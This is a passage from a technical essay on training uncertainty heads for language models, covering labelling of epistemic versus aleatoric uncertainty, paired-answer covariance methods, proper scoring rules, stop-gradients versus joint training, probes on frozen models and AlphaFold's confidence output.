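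A head could learn this by copying the small model's entropy, because the two models' entropies are strongly correlated. To prevent that, Ahdritz and colleagues kept only tokens where the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, about the spread of four to eight equally likely tokens. They labelled a token epistemic if the larger model's entropy was below 0.2 and aleatoric if it was within 0.1 of the small model's, and discarded the rest. They then balanced the two classes, both overall and for each preceding token, so that a head couldn't succeed by learning, for example, that uncertainty is high after a full stop.

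A linear probe on the hidden states of LLaMA 7B predicted the labels from LLaMA 30B with an AUROC of 0.94 on Wikipedia articles. The best threshold on the small model's own entropy scored 0.54. Without further training, the Wikipedia probe scored 0.82 on code, 0.79 on European Parliament proceedings and 0.88 on a question-and-answer site. These figures exclude the unclear middle cases. When Ahdritz and colleagues included them, accuracy with LLaMA 65B as the larger model fell from about 85% to about 75%.

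These probes read frozen, fully pretrained models, so they show that the information is present but don't test whether training the backbone on the labels would improve it. They also cover only tokens on which the small model is already uncertain, so a head trained this way would learn nothing about false beliefs that the model holds confidently.

The labels contain two kinds of noise. Where the larger model hasn't learned a fact either, the label wrongly marks the small model's uncertainty as aleatoric. The larger model may also have memorised a passage, which makes it assign high probability to words that nobody could have predicted. To avoid memorised passages, Ahdritz and colleagues used text that neither model had trained on, such as newly created Wikipedia articles. This is harder to do in pretraining, because the larger model has probably trained on much of the same corpus.

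The compute needed for labelling depends on how many tokens are labelled. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes 2 operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes 6. Labelling every token with a 65-billion-parameter model would therefore take about three times as much compute as training a 7-billion-parameter model on the same tokens, while labelling 1% of them would add about 3% to the training compute. A developer training its largest model has no larger model to take labels from.

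The head can also be trained to predict how much several models of similar ability disagree. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (Park, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition of epistemic uncertainty, which is the entropy of the models' average prediction minus the average of their entropies. If two models both give a coin flip a 50% chance of heads, this is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0 nats. If one model is certain the answer is Ouagadougou and the other is certain it is Bobo-Dioulasso, their average is also an even split, but each model's own entropy is zero, so the result is 0.69.

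Running several full-size models takes a lot of compute, so Park and colleagues instead use small draft models, which some systems already run to speed up text generation. They report up to 37% less error in estimating the large models' disagreement on GSM8K. However, those large models were copies of one model with random noise added to their parameters, and their disagreement may differ from the model's real ignorance. Models that share training data or an architecture can also agree on the same mistake.

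### Predicting two independent answers

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) solves the noise problem by training a model on two independent answers to each question. The model predicts the first answer, then predicts the second after seeing the first. The more the first answer changes its prediction of the second, the less the model knew, just as looking at a neighbour's paper helps a student who doesn't know the answer but not an expert.

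The table applies this to the two contexts, where A stands for heads or Ouagadougou and B for tails or Bobo-Dioulasso. We assume the people who answer the second question know the capital, so they always agree.

| | Coin | Unknown capital |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first answer is A | 50% | 50% |
| Both answers are A | 25% | 50% |
| One answer is A and the other B | 50% | 0% |
| Both answers are B | 25% | 50% |
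| Chance that the second is A if the first was A | 50% | 100% |
| Covariance | 0.25 − 0.5² = 0 | 0.50 − 0.5² = 0.25 |

The covariance is the probability that both answers are A minus what that probability would be if the first answer revealed nothing about the second. Johnson and colleagues prove that if the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, the covariance equals the squared gap between the model's probability and the true one, averaged over all the inputs the model can't tell apart. This fits the example, where the coin's true probability is 0.5, so the gap is 0. The true probability of Ouagadougou could be either 0 or 1 given the model's information, so the gap is 0.5 and its square is 0.25.

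A small covariance also guarantees that most of the true probabilities are close to the prediction. For example, if the model predicts 50% for a set of coins with a covariance of at most 0.0005, at least 95% of those coins must land heads between 40% and 60% of the time.

For a sentence, the model computes the probability of its own answer twice, once normally and once as if an expert had just given the same answer. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a measure of confidence, which is 0.5/0.5 = 1 for the coin and 0.5/1 = 0.5 for the capital. Again assuming calibration, the chance that the answer is one the experts would never give is at most one minus this ratio.

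Johnson and colleagues tested this with a small language model that answered questions about the digits of π. Its training examples were true statements that described a digit in various ways, such as by its name, its spelling or whether it was even. For digit 2,506, which the model hadn't learned, it gave "Sure, that's six" a probability of 0.8%. That probability alone is a poor measure of confidence, since a correct sentence might also be unlikely because of its wording. When the model was shown the same sentence as a first answer, the probability of giving it again rose to 3.2%. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a confidence of 0.25. Over the first 3,000 digits, the rate of false statements was generally a little below the limit that the method predicts. But calibration sometimes failed, and a few malformed answers received confidence values of 10,000 or more, although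 the maximum should be 1.

The method also did well on ambiguous photographs that more than 50 people had labelled, where the researchers could measure the actual gap. The best pair model predicted an average squared gap of 0.054, and the actual figure was 0.052. An ensemble of eight ordinary networks predicted 0.014 from their disagreement, but the actual figure was 0.053. On a harder version of the task, the ensemble's actual figure rose to 0.148 while its estimate stayed at 0.014. Disagreement between models can therefore miss a weakness that they all share.

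Pairs also make direct error prediction more useful. Johnson and colleagues note that Lahlou and colleagues trained a model in 2021 to predict the squared difference between two numerical answers, which on average is twice the noise. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, two coin flips have an average squared difference of 0.5, so the noise is 0.25. A 50% prediction also has a squared error of 0.25, so subtracting the noise leaves no error due to ignorance. A 50% prediction about the capital has the same squared error, but the two answers never differ, so the noise is zero and the full 0.25 is due to ignorance.

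Ordinary text rarely supplies such pairs. Most contexts longer than a few dozen tokens occur only once in a corpus, and those that recur are often copies. If a thousand sites copy a web page reporting that a coin came up heads, every pair of copies agrees, so the coin's randomness would be mistaken for ignorance. Two replies to the same forum question are closer to independent, but the second writer may have read the first reply. A model can't generate the pairs itself either, because it would draw both answers independently from its own distribution. It would name Ouagadougou twice only 25% of the time, and the covariance would be zero in every context.

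Ilia and Aziz's collection of human continuations has the right form but is far smaller than a pretraining corpus. Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting paired answers for fine-tuning, which is more realistic. But pairs only measure how well the model can predict what people would answer. If everyone repeats the same false date and the model has learned it, seeing one person's answer won't change its prediction of another's, so the pairs won't reveal the error.

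Ahdritz and colleagues tried a related test that needs no pairs or training. They put a possible next token into the prompt as a hint and checked whether the model copied it, expecting more copying when the model lacked knowledge. For LLaMA 7B, the test separated the two kinds of token with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71. For the Pythia models, the test was close to chance, so a model doesn't reliably learn this behaviour from pretraining alone.

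### Scoring a probability of error

When the target is a yes-or-no event, the head needs a loss that is lowest on average when it predicts the true probability. Suppose 30% of the answers in a group are wrong and the head can't distinguish the wrong answers from the right ones. The table gives the average penalty for four estimates of the chance of error.

| Head's estimate | Squared error (Brier) | Log score | Absolute error |
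|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

If 30% of a model's answers are wrong and the head gives each answer a 10% chance of error, the squared error, or Brier score, is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 on the wrong answers and 0.1² = 0.01 on the rest, which averages 0.25. The average Brier and log scores are both lowest when the head estimates the true rate, 30%, which makes them proper scoring rules. The average absolute error is lowest at an estimate of 0%, and a head trained on it would learn to report no chance of error whenever the true chance is below half.

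*Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) splits the expected loss under a proper rule into a part that nothing can remove and a part due to the learner's imperfect knowledge. With the Brier score and a true probability of 30%, the first part is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and the second is the squared gap between the estimate and 30%. Only the second part falls as the head learns, so a head's loss can stay high simply because the errors are hard to predict from its inputs.

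The log score penalizes misjudged small probabilities more heavily than the Brier score does. If the true error rate is 1% and the head estimates 0.1%, the Brier score rises by only 0.00008 above its minimum, the same as for an estimate of 30.9% when the truth is 30%. The log score rises by 0.014 in the first case and 0.0002 in the second. Training with the log score therefore pushes the head harder to get small probabilities right, which matters if the model is usually correct. But the log score is also more sensitive to bad labels. If the head gives a correct answer a 0.1% chance of error and the grading program wrongly marks it as an error, the log penalty is 6.9, while the Brier penalty can't exceed 1.

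### Why a single outcome can't reward honesty about ignorance

Some researchers have designed heads that output a second-order distribution instead of a single number. This distribution assigns probabilities to possible values of the true probability. An honest report for the coin would put all its weight on 50%. For the capital, it would put half its weight on a 100% probability that the answer is Ouagadougou and half on a 0% probability. The spread of the distribution would measure epistemic uncertainty.

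Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, conclude that there seems to be no loss function that rewards honest reports of this kind as proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities. The example shows why. An ordinary loss compares the report with one observed answer, so its expected value in either context is

½ × loss(report, A) + ½ × loss(report, B)

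This formula is the same for the coin and the capital, so the report with the lowest expected loss for one also has the lowest for the other. No choice of loss can therefore make each honest report the best one in its own context.

Common losses even penalise the honest report about the capital. Suppose the loss is the squared error averaged over the probabilities in the report. Putting all the weight on 50% gives a loss of 0.25 whichever answer appears. Splitting the weight equally between 0 and 100% gives a loss of 0.5, because half of the report is right and the other half is off by 1. Training therefore favours a report with no spread. Several methods add a penalty that pushes reports towards a wide spread, but the width then depends largely on how strong the developer makes that penalty. In Johnson and colleagues' photograph test, one such method, evidential deep learning, predicted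 an average squared gap of 0.053 when the actual gap was 0.430.

Despite this result, an uncertainty head can predict the chance of an observable event, such as a wrong answer. That prediction is an ordinary probability, so the Brier and log scores work for it. The result does limit what a developer can learn from single outcomes about why the event has that chance.

Scoring the head on pairs of answers avoids the limit. Both answers are A 25% of the time for the coin and 50% of the time for the capital, so the best prediction for the pair under an ordinary log score differs between the two contexts. However, pairs reveal only the average and spread of the true probability, not its full distribution. Using a larger model's confidence also avoids the limit, because that confidence is an observable label that the head can predict under a proper score. But the head then estimates whether the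 larger model would be confident, which is a good measure of ignorance only if the larger model's predictions are close to the true probabilities.

### Buying hints with confidence

DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, trained a confidence estimate without any separate labels for it. They added a branch to an image classifier that outputs a confidence c between 0 and 1. During training, the network can lower c to receive part of the correct answer as a hint, for which it pays a penalty. If p is the probability it gave to the correct class, then

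p′ = c·p + (1 − c)

loss = −log p′ − λ·log c

At c = 1, the network gets no hint and no penalty. As c approaches 0, it gets almost the whole answer, but the penalty grows without limit. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes that without the penalty, the network could always set c to 0 and copy the target. At test time, the network gets no hints, and c is used only as a confidence score.

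Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the best confidence, c = λ/((1 + λ)(1 − p)), capped at 1. The table uses λ = 0.5. Its last column compares the classifier's gradient toward the correct answer with the gradient it would have received without a hint.

| Probability of the correct class | Best c | Loss without a hint | Loss with the best c | Share of gradient left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
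| 0.9 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 1.61 | 0.84 | 12.5% |

The branch computes c from the input, without access to the correct class, so in practice it learns a compromise across similar inputs. Lowering c where the classifier tends to fail still reduces the loss. But c is not the probability that the classifier is right, because it depends on λ as well as on p. It also can't distinguish the coin from the capital, because in both contexts the model gives 0.5 to whichever answer turns out to be correct, which makes the best c 0.67.

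A poor choice of λ makes the estimates useless. At λ = 0.05, the penalty for using hints is so small that the best c is 0.48 even when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9. At λ = 4, the best c is 1, meaning no hint, even when that probability is only 0.2. The right λ also changes during training. DeVries and Taylor found that as the classifier improved, c often drifted to 1 for every image.

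They fixed this by setting a target, called the budget, for the average value of −log c. When the average is above the budget, the training program raises λ, which increases the penalty for using hints. When the average is below the budget, the program lowers λ. Most of their experiments used a budget of 0.3, which the network could meet by, for example, setting c to 0.3 on a quarter of the images and to 1 on the others.

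A large network can memorise a small training set until it makes no mistakes, but it still has to use up the budget, so DeVries and Taylor saw it assign low confidence to easy images. They cropped, flipped and partly masked the images to keep some of them difficult. The problem should matter less in language-model pretraining, where the model keeps making wrong predictions.

The loss of gradient is likely to matter more. At p = 0.2, the classifier's gradient from a mistake is only an eighth of its usual size, and DeVries and Taylor found that the network sometimes relied on hints instead of learning difficult distinctions. Giving hints on only half of each batch solved this in their experiments. But pretraining aims to learn as much as possible from each token, so even the remaining loss of gradient could be a serious drawback.

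The trained classifiers were about as accurate as ordinary ones, with CIFAR-10 error rates of 3.46% against 3.25% for one architecture and 5.44% against 5.28% for another. The predicted confidence detected images from other datasets better than the top class probability did, raising the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.957 for the first architecture and from 0.939 to 0.971 for the second. These tests mostly covered unfamiliar images rather than the classifier's mistakes on familiar ones, and none used a language model. Adding an "I don't know" token to a language model's vocabulary creates a similar trade-off for text, since the model can assign probability to that token when its prediction is uncertain.

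### Rare errors and the weight λ

When errors are rare, a head that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones can still get a good Brier score. If 5% of a model's answers are wrong, a head that always outputs 5% has a Brier score of 0.0475 and an AUROC of 0.5. The same problem occurs when most answers are wrong. "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" warns that its Brier scores on GSM8K are somewhat misleading because the model failed most of the questions and the head gave those a low P(IK). A head's Brier score is more informative when reported with the score of a constant prediction equal to the error rate.

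Balancing the training set, as Ahdritz and colleagues did, forces the head to learn what distinguishes the two classes. But a proper scoring rule trains the head to predict probabilities that match the training data, so its estimates of error will be too high if errors are rarer in real use. Suppose a head trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers gives an 85% chance of error, which is odds of 0.85/0.15, or 5.7 to 1. If only 5% of real answers are wrong, the developer has to multiply these odds by 0.05/0.95, which gives 0.30 to 1, or a 23% chance of error. Giving errors extra weight in the loss distorts the estimates in the same way and needs the same correction.

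Balanced tests can overstate how well a head performs. Ahdritz and colleagues report that their method had high precision but low recall on unbalanced text. Most of the tokens it flagged were real cases of epistemic uncertainty, but it missed many others.

In DeVries and Taylor's method, λ sets the penalty for using a hint. The λ in the joint pretraining loss serves a different purpose, so their budget rule doesn't apply to it directly. None of these experiments tested values of λ for pretraining a language model.

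The sizes of the two losses' gradients in the shared backbone, and whether they point in similar directions, are a better guide to weighting the losses than the sizes of the losses themselves. A loss may be large because of noise that no training can remove, and that part of the loss produces no consistent gradient. A small gradient that consistently opposes the language gradient can do more harm than a larger one that agrees with it.

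The choice of target also determines how many labels the head gets. Next-token error gives one at every position, but whole-answer correctness might give one for every thousand tokens. With labels that sparse, dividing both losses by the total number of tokens gives the head's loss a thousandth of the weight that λ suggests. Averaging the head's loss over only the labelled positions keeps the full weight, but a few noisy labels then determine the head's entire gradient in each batch. This is a reason to use large batches, as the Anthropic researchers did.

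A developer could choose λ by training several small models with different values, including zero, and comparing their next-token loss and the AUROC of their heads on new text. The λ = 0 run is the baseline, an ordinary base model. Its head gets no training, so the developer would need to fit a probe afterwards to compare AUROC. If a stop-gradient blocks the head's gradients from the backbone, λ can't affect the language model and mostly sets how fast the head learns.

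## Choosing whether the head changes the model or only reads it

A developer who trains an uncertainty head alongside a language model has to decide whether the head's errors should change the backbone. Backpropagation works back through the heads and then the backbone to compute how each parameter affected the language-modeling loss and the uncertainty loss. A stop-gradient sets the uncertainty loss's gradient to zero where it would enter the backbone, so that loss updates only the uncertainty head's own parameters.

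Suppose a small increase in one backbone parameter would raise the language loss at a rate of 0.3 and lower the head's loss at a rate of 0.5. With a stop-gradient, the head's loss doesn't affect the backbone, so training lowers the parameter exactly as in ordinary pretraining. In joint training, the head's loss is multiplied by λ. With λ = 0.1, the combined rate is 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25, so training still lowers the parameter, but a little more slowly. With λ = 1, the rate is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so training raises the parameter and makes the model worse at predicting text.

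A stop-gradient therefore removes the risk to the language model, unless the head's gradients count towards gradient clipping. Many training programs shrink all gradients together when their total size gets too large, so including the head's gradients in that total can still slow the backbone's learning. As with a frozen model, the head can use only what the backbone already computes. If the backbone has some form of self-monitoring, the head may learn to use it, but training the head can't create it. Joint training might create it, because it adjusts the backbone to compute whatever helps predict errors, even if that is of little use for predicting the next token.

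A stop-gradient head trained during pretraining should end up close to a probe fitted afterwards. Its scores during the run show when errors become detectable, but a developer who only wants an error detector loses little by waiting to fit a probe until the model is finished.

### The gradient through the label

The head's estimate depends on the backbone through the hidden state, and its target may depend on the backbone too. If the label is whether the model's top token was wrong, no gradient passes through the label, because a tiny change in the parameters almost never changes which token ranks first. Joint training then makes the hidden states more informative about errors, and any change in the errors themselves is a side effect.

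A head that predicts the loss is different, because the loss varies smoothly with the parameters. Suppose the penalty is the squared difference between the predicted and actual loss, and the head predicts 1.2 for a token whose actual loss is 0.8. The penalty shrinks if the prediction falls or if the actual loss rises. With λ = 0.1, the push to raise the actual loss cancels 8% of the language gradient for that token. If the actual loss is 2.0, the penalty instead pushes it down, which strengthens the language gradient by 16%. The model would therefore learn less from tokens whose loss is below the prediction and more from those whose loss is above it. A stop-gradient on the label prevents this while still letting the head's gradient reach the hidden states.

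### Heads fitted to frozen models

Most of the evidence from language models concerns heads that read the model without changing it. In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) fitted uncertainty heads to finished, frozen assistants from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families. They call the heads "pre-trained" only because other people can download them ready to use.

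For each token, their head receives the probabilities of the most likely next tokens and a set of attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token influences the computation at the current one. It doesn't use hidden states. The attention weights come from every layer, but only for the one to five preceding tokens. A small network of one or two transformer layers combines this information across the answer. The head then averages the result over the tokens of one factual claim and outputs the chance that the claim is false.

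To get labels, Shelmanov and colleagues had each model write texts such as biographies of fairly famous people. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, split the texts into claims and classified each one as supported, unsupported or too general to check. The labels were about 90% accurate, but 83% in German. Labelling one model's answers to 3,300 biography prompts cost about $100.

The table compares methods on Mistral 7B after training on biographies alone. The score, PR-AUC, is roughly the share of flagged claims that are unsupported, averaged over different flagging thresholds. Scoring claims at random would give a PR-AUC about equal to the share of all claims that are unsupported. Claim-conditioned probability was the best method that needs no training labels. SAPLMA is a small network that reads hidden states, Factoscope follows how candidate tokens change from layer to layer, and Lookback Lens compares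 attention to the prompt with attention to the model's own text.

| Method | Biographies | Cities | Movies | Books | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random score | 0.291 | 0.205 | 0.099 | 0.110 | 0.117 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.496 | 0.368 | 0.267 | 0.167 | 0.196 |
| SAPLMA | 0.536 | 0.435 | 0.269 | 0.292 | 0.350 |
| Factoscope | 0.611 | 0.468 | 0.344 | 0.315 | 0.279 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.557 | 0.449 | 0.254 | 0.259 | 0.257 |
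| Uncertainty head | 0.660 | 0.487 | 0.466 | 0.395 | 0.340 |

The uncertainty head beat the label-free method on every topic and lost to another trained method only on landmarks. It is still far from reliable. At many thresholds, most of the claims it flags about books are true.

Hidden states were a poor input. On held-out biographies, a head that read only hidden states scored 0.582, while one that read attention and probabilities scored 0.642. Adding hidden states to the second head lowered its score to 0.589. Shelmanov and colleagues found that heads with hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the data, while attention-based heads sometimes showed no overfitting after ten. Hidden states contain a lot of information about the topic, which a head can memorise when it has only a few thousand training texts. Pretraining would supply far more labels, so heads that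 read hidden states might overfit less there.

The heads also transferred across languages. A head for Gemma 2 9B trained on English biographies scored 0.556 in Chinese, 0.581 in Russian and 0.455 in German, compared with 0.444, 0.493 and 0.306 for the best label-free methods. Adding more topics to the training data made little difference. In an earlier version of the paper, Shelmanov and colleagues report gains of at most 0.02 on topics left out of training, but the P(IK) value head improved a lot with more varied tasks. The results probably differ because biographies and descriptions of landmarks are the same kind of writing, so these tests provide little evidence about transfer to code or arithmetic.

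Which model's mistakes the head trains on matters more. Shelmanov and colleagues trained a head for Gemma on text generated by Mistral, and it beat the label-free methods but did much worse than a head trained on Gemma's own answers. The head could be picking up something specific to Gemma's knowledge, or it could equally be, as they suggest, that Gemma's internal signals look different when it processes text it would not have generated.

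### Checking steps of reasoning

Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Confidence*, applied the same design to single steps of reasoning. They froze two models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4, and trained heads with fewer than 10 million parameters on three solutions to each of 10,800 maths problems. Either the larger model DeepSeek-R1 or the frozen model itself labelled each step right or wrong. Ni and colleagues call the second arrangement self-supervised, but the model was also given the reference answer, so its labels weren't based on its own knowledge alone.

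The table compares the heads with process reward models, which are separate language models trained to grade reasoning steps. It gives the average PR-AUC for detecting wrong steps in Qwen3-8B's reasoning. The heads were trained on maths but not on planning or general questions.

| Method | Parameters | Maths | Planning and general questions | All eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random score | none | 0.129 | 0.368 | 0.278 |
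| Qwen3-8B's own output probability | none | 0.174 | 0.418 | 0.326 |
| Best process reward model | about 7 billion | 0.514 | 0.595 | 0.565 |
| Head with the model's own labels | under 10 million | 0.461 | 0.618 | 0.559 |
| Head with DeepSeek-R1 labels | under 10 million | 0.441 | 0.617 | 0.551 |

A tiny head nearly matched a grader hundreds of times its size because the frozen model had already done most of the computation. Combining the head's score with that of one such grader, a process reward model, raised PR-AUC from 0.586 to 0.613 on one maths dataset and from 0.613 to 0.674 on another. The internal signals therefore seem to add information to what a grader can find in the text, although combining any two imperfect graders with different faults might also improve results.

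The advantage nearly disappeared when Ni and colleagues used the scores to choose among complete solutions. With five or ten attempts per problem, the two heads raised average accuracy from 59.8% to 62.3% and 62.8%, while the best process reward models reached 61.5%. But choosing by the model's own output probability gave 62.7%, even though that probability was much worse at finding wrong steps. Perfect selection would have given 72.1%. Developers therefore need to test a head on the specific task they want it for.

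### A linear head for deciding what to automate

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, tested the simplest kind of head, a weighted sum of the 2,304 numbers in the final hidden state of gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model. They fitted it to about 75,000 answers, each labelled right or wrong. About 98% of the questions came from SQuAD, where the model is given a passage containing the answer. Generating the answers took six hours on one GPU, and fitting the head took less than two minutes.

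The head's AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.80 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and 0.57 for the model's stated confidence. Alves and Vermeersch then asked what share of answers a company could accept without review if it required them to be 95% accurate. It could accept 62.1% using the head and at most 22.7% using any other method. Out of 1,000 answers, a company using the head would accept 621, about 31 of them wrong, and send the other 379 to reviewers, who would find about 163 errors.

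The raw estimates were too low, partly because Alves and Vermeersch had given errors extra weight in training. This produced a calibration error of 0.22, which a simple rescaling reduced to 0.006.

On six other question-answering datasets, the head's average AUROC was 0.82, still the best of any method tested. But the share of answers a company could accept at 95% accuracy fell to 20.7%, partly because the model itself was less accurate there. Those datasets also supply a passage with each question. An uncertainty head would be most useful when there is no passage and the model has to rely on what it learned in training. Only 164 test questions had no passage, and on those the head's AUROC was 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.70.

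Alves and Vermeersch also trained classifiers on only the text of the passage, question and answer. These scored 0.80. The gap between 0.80 and 0.88 isn't clear evidence of self-monitoring, because the text classifiers compressed the three separately and so couldn't easily check the answer against the passage. The language model processes all three together, so its hidden state may simply reflect better processing of the text.

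All of these heads only read frozen models, so they can't show whether joint training would add any information about errors.

### Networks trained to predict themselves

The P(IK) value head is the nearest example of joint training in a language model, though it came after pretraining. Clearer evidence that an auxiliary head can reshape a network comes from small classifiers. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to classify an input and, at the same time, to predict the values in some of their own layers. The loss was

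L = w_c·L_classification + w_s·(average squared difference between predicted and actual values)

Neither side of the difference between the layer's predicted and actual values had a stop-gradient, so training could either improve the predictions or change the layer to make its values easier to predict.

Premakumar and colleagues used three tasks: recognising handwritten digits, classifying small colour photographs, and deciding whether film reviews were positive. They trained each version ten times and compared it with ordinary networks. Before measuring complexity, they removed the extra outputs so that all the networks had the same structure.

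One measure was the spread of the weights in the last layer. A narrow spread means that many weights are close to zero and contribute little. The other was the real log canonical threshold, which estimates how many parameters effectively matter from how the loss behaves around the trained solution. Both measures were lower with self-prediction on all three tasks, and the threshold generally fell further as w_s increased.

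Self-prediction changed accuracy very little for most of the digit networks. It didn't improve accuracy on photographs, and it raised accuracy on film reviews slightly. But digit networks with 64 or 128 hidden units failed to learn the digits properly when w_s was 20 or 50. Small networks seem to have too little capacity for both tasks when the auxiliary loss has a large weight. A language model of any size could face a similar conflict, because there is always more it could learn about text during pretraining. But an uncertainty head predicts only one number per position, which is much less demanding than predicting a whole layer.

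Self-prediction in the digit networks also differs from error prediction because the output layer could in principle succeed by copying. It receives the hidden layer's values and has to reproduce them. An uncertainty head can't copy its target, because whether the model is wrong depends on a correct answer that the head never receives. The experiments show that an auxiliary loss can restructure a network, but not that the new structure would contain more information about errors.

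### A more legible network or a simpler one

If a jointly trained head predicts errors better, the network's hidden states may now expose information that was missing or hard to extract before. Or the network may have become simpler, so that its errors follow a pattern that is easier to predict.

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions about small rivers correctly, and its head can't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. The head's best estimate is 50% for every question, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. If the hidden states change to separate right answers from wrong ones, the score could fall to 0 while the answers stay the same. The score could also fall to 0 if the model started getting all the European rivers right and all the others wrong. If 50 of the rivers were European, accuracy would still be 50%, and the head could predict correctness from the continent alone.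 But the model would now get many questions wrong that it used to answer correctly.

Average accuracy wouldn't reveal a change in which questions the model gets wrong. A developer would have to compare its errors question by question with those of an otherwise identical model trained without the head's gradient. A stop-gradient on the label makes such a change less likely because it keeps the head's loss from acting on the errors directly, but changes to the shared hidden states can still affect which answers are right.

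*Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, by Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), provides some support for legibility. They trained image classifiers with 95% of the loss weight on classification and 5% on predicting the network's own attention. They then recorded the attention patterns, scrambled half of them, and trained other networks to tell the real patterns from the scrambled ones. The table gives their accuracy, where chance is 50%.

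| | Judging network had learned to predict its own attention | Judging network had not |
|---|---|---|
| Observed network had learned to predict its own attention | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Observed network had not | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Training the observed network made the larger difference and did not significantly affect image classification. Pairs of networks also played a game in which they coloured a picture together and lost points for overlapping. Pairs in which both networks predicted their own attention earned the highest rewards.

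However, the networks that predicted their attention also had layers that switched some of it off, and Farrell and colleagues recorded the sparser pattern that remained. For the ordinary networks, they recorded the full pattern. Scrambling may be easier to detect in a sparse pattern, in which case the networks that predicted their attention were easier to read because they were simpler. The experiment therefore can't separate the two explanations. Neither it nor Premakumar and colleagues' work involved predicting errors.

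### AlphaFold's confidence output

AlphaFold, a much larger precedent from biology, is a network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a confidence output called pLDDT, which small networks compute from the final activations for each amino acid. It predicts a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the predicted distances between that amino acid and its neighbours match the distances found by experiment.

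Across 10,795 protein chains whose structures were newer than any in the training data, predicted and actual accuracy had a correlation of 0.76, so the confidence score accounted for about 58% of the variation in actual accuracy between chains. The score was also well calibrated on average, with the fitted line giving an actual score of about 88.6 for a predicted score of 90.

Biologists use these estimates alongside the predictions. Google DeepMind (2021) advises readers to consider the confidence measures when interpreting the predicted positions, and it supplies a second measure for how the parts of a protein sit relative to one another. AlphaFold's confidence can be high for the shape of each part but low for how the parts fit together. Similarly, a long answer from a language model can contain sound individual claims and a doubtful conclusion, and a single number for the whole answer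 would not show this.

How the confidence loss affected the rest of AlphaFold is less certain. The total training loss includes a small term for confidence, and NeSI's *AlphaFold2 Pipeline*, a training guide, explains that all of the network's parameters train at once. This suggests joint training but doesn't establish it, because a head behind a stop-gradient also trains in the same run as everything else. Jumper and colleagues' description of the confidence networks doesn't indicate whether the gradient continues into the main network. AlphaFold is good evidence that a confidence output can train alongside a large network and be useful, but not that such an output improves the network's internal representations.

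Structure prediction also has much better labels than text, which rarely has a single right answer. The training program can compare each predicted structure with an experimental one and score every amino acid, without a human or model to grade it. Experiments contain errors, and some parts of proteins have no fixed shape, but most of a protein has one structure to match.

AlphaFold also produces its whole answer at once, so the training program can score the complete answer immediately. Its developers therefore didn't have to choose between plentiful next-token labels and whole-answer labels, which take more work to produce. They also didn't have to train the model to express its confidence in words, since users see the estimate as a separate number.

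### The settings compared

| Setting | Effect on the backbone | What a good result can show | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head fitted to a frozen, finished model | None | The model's internal signals contain information about its errors | The head learns which topics are hard and fails on new tasks |
| Head trained during pretraining with a stop-gradient | None, if the head doesn't count towards the limit on total gradient size | When in pretraining that information appears | The head gains little over a later probe |
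| Joint training with a stop-gradient on the label | Hidden states change to carry more information about errors | The head's gradient adds information, if the joint model beats an ordinary model with a probe | The model gets worse at predicting text |
| Joint training with a gradient through the label as well | Hidden states change, and so does the pattern of errors | The errors have become easier to predict | The model fails more consistently without knowing more about its errors |

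## Building the objective into pretraining

A developer who trains the uncertainty head together with the model has to decide when to start training the head. This could begin at the first training step, after the model has learned something, or during continued pretraining, when a finished base model is trained further on ordinary text. The timing matters because the head's labels come from the model's own errors, which change as the model learns.

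### A moving target

At the first step, the model's parameters are random, so it spreads its probability almost evenly across the vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens, this gives a loss of about 10.4, and the model's top token is nearly always wrong. A head that predicts the chance of error can therefore get an almost perfect Brier score by always predicting 100%. It can't learn to tell right predictions from wrong ones until the model makes enough right ones.

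Later in pretraining, the same estimates become badly wrong. Suppose a model fails 90% of some class of question early in pretraining and 30% near the end. A head that still estimates 90% then has a Brier score of 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57, while a head that estimates 30% scores 0.21. Always estimating 50% would give 0.25, so training on stale labels can be much worse than having no labels. The hidden states also drift, so the head has to keep relearning how to read them even when its estimates are still about right.

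Next-token labels avoid most of this problem because they always come from the current model, so the head lags only because it takes time to learn. The training program also computes the labels before the model trains on that batch, so in a single pass through the corpus, nearly every label measures the model on text it hasn't seen.

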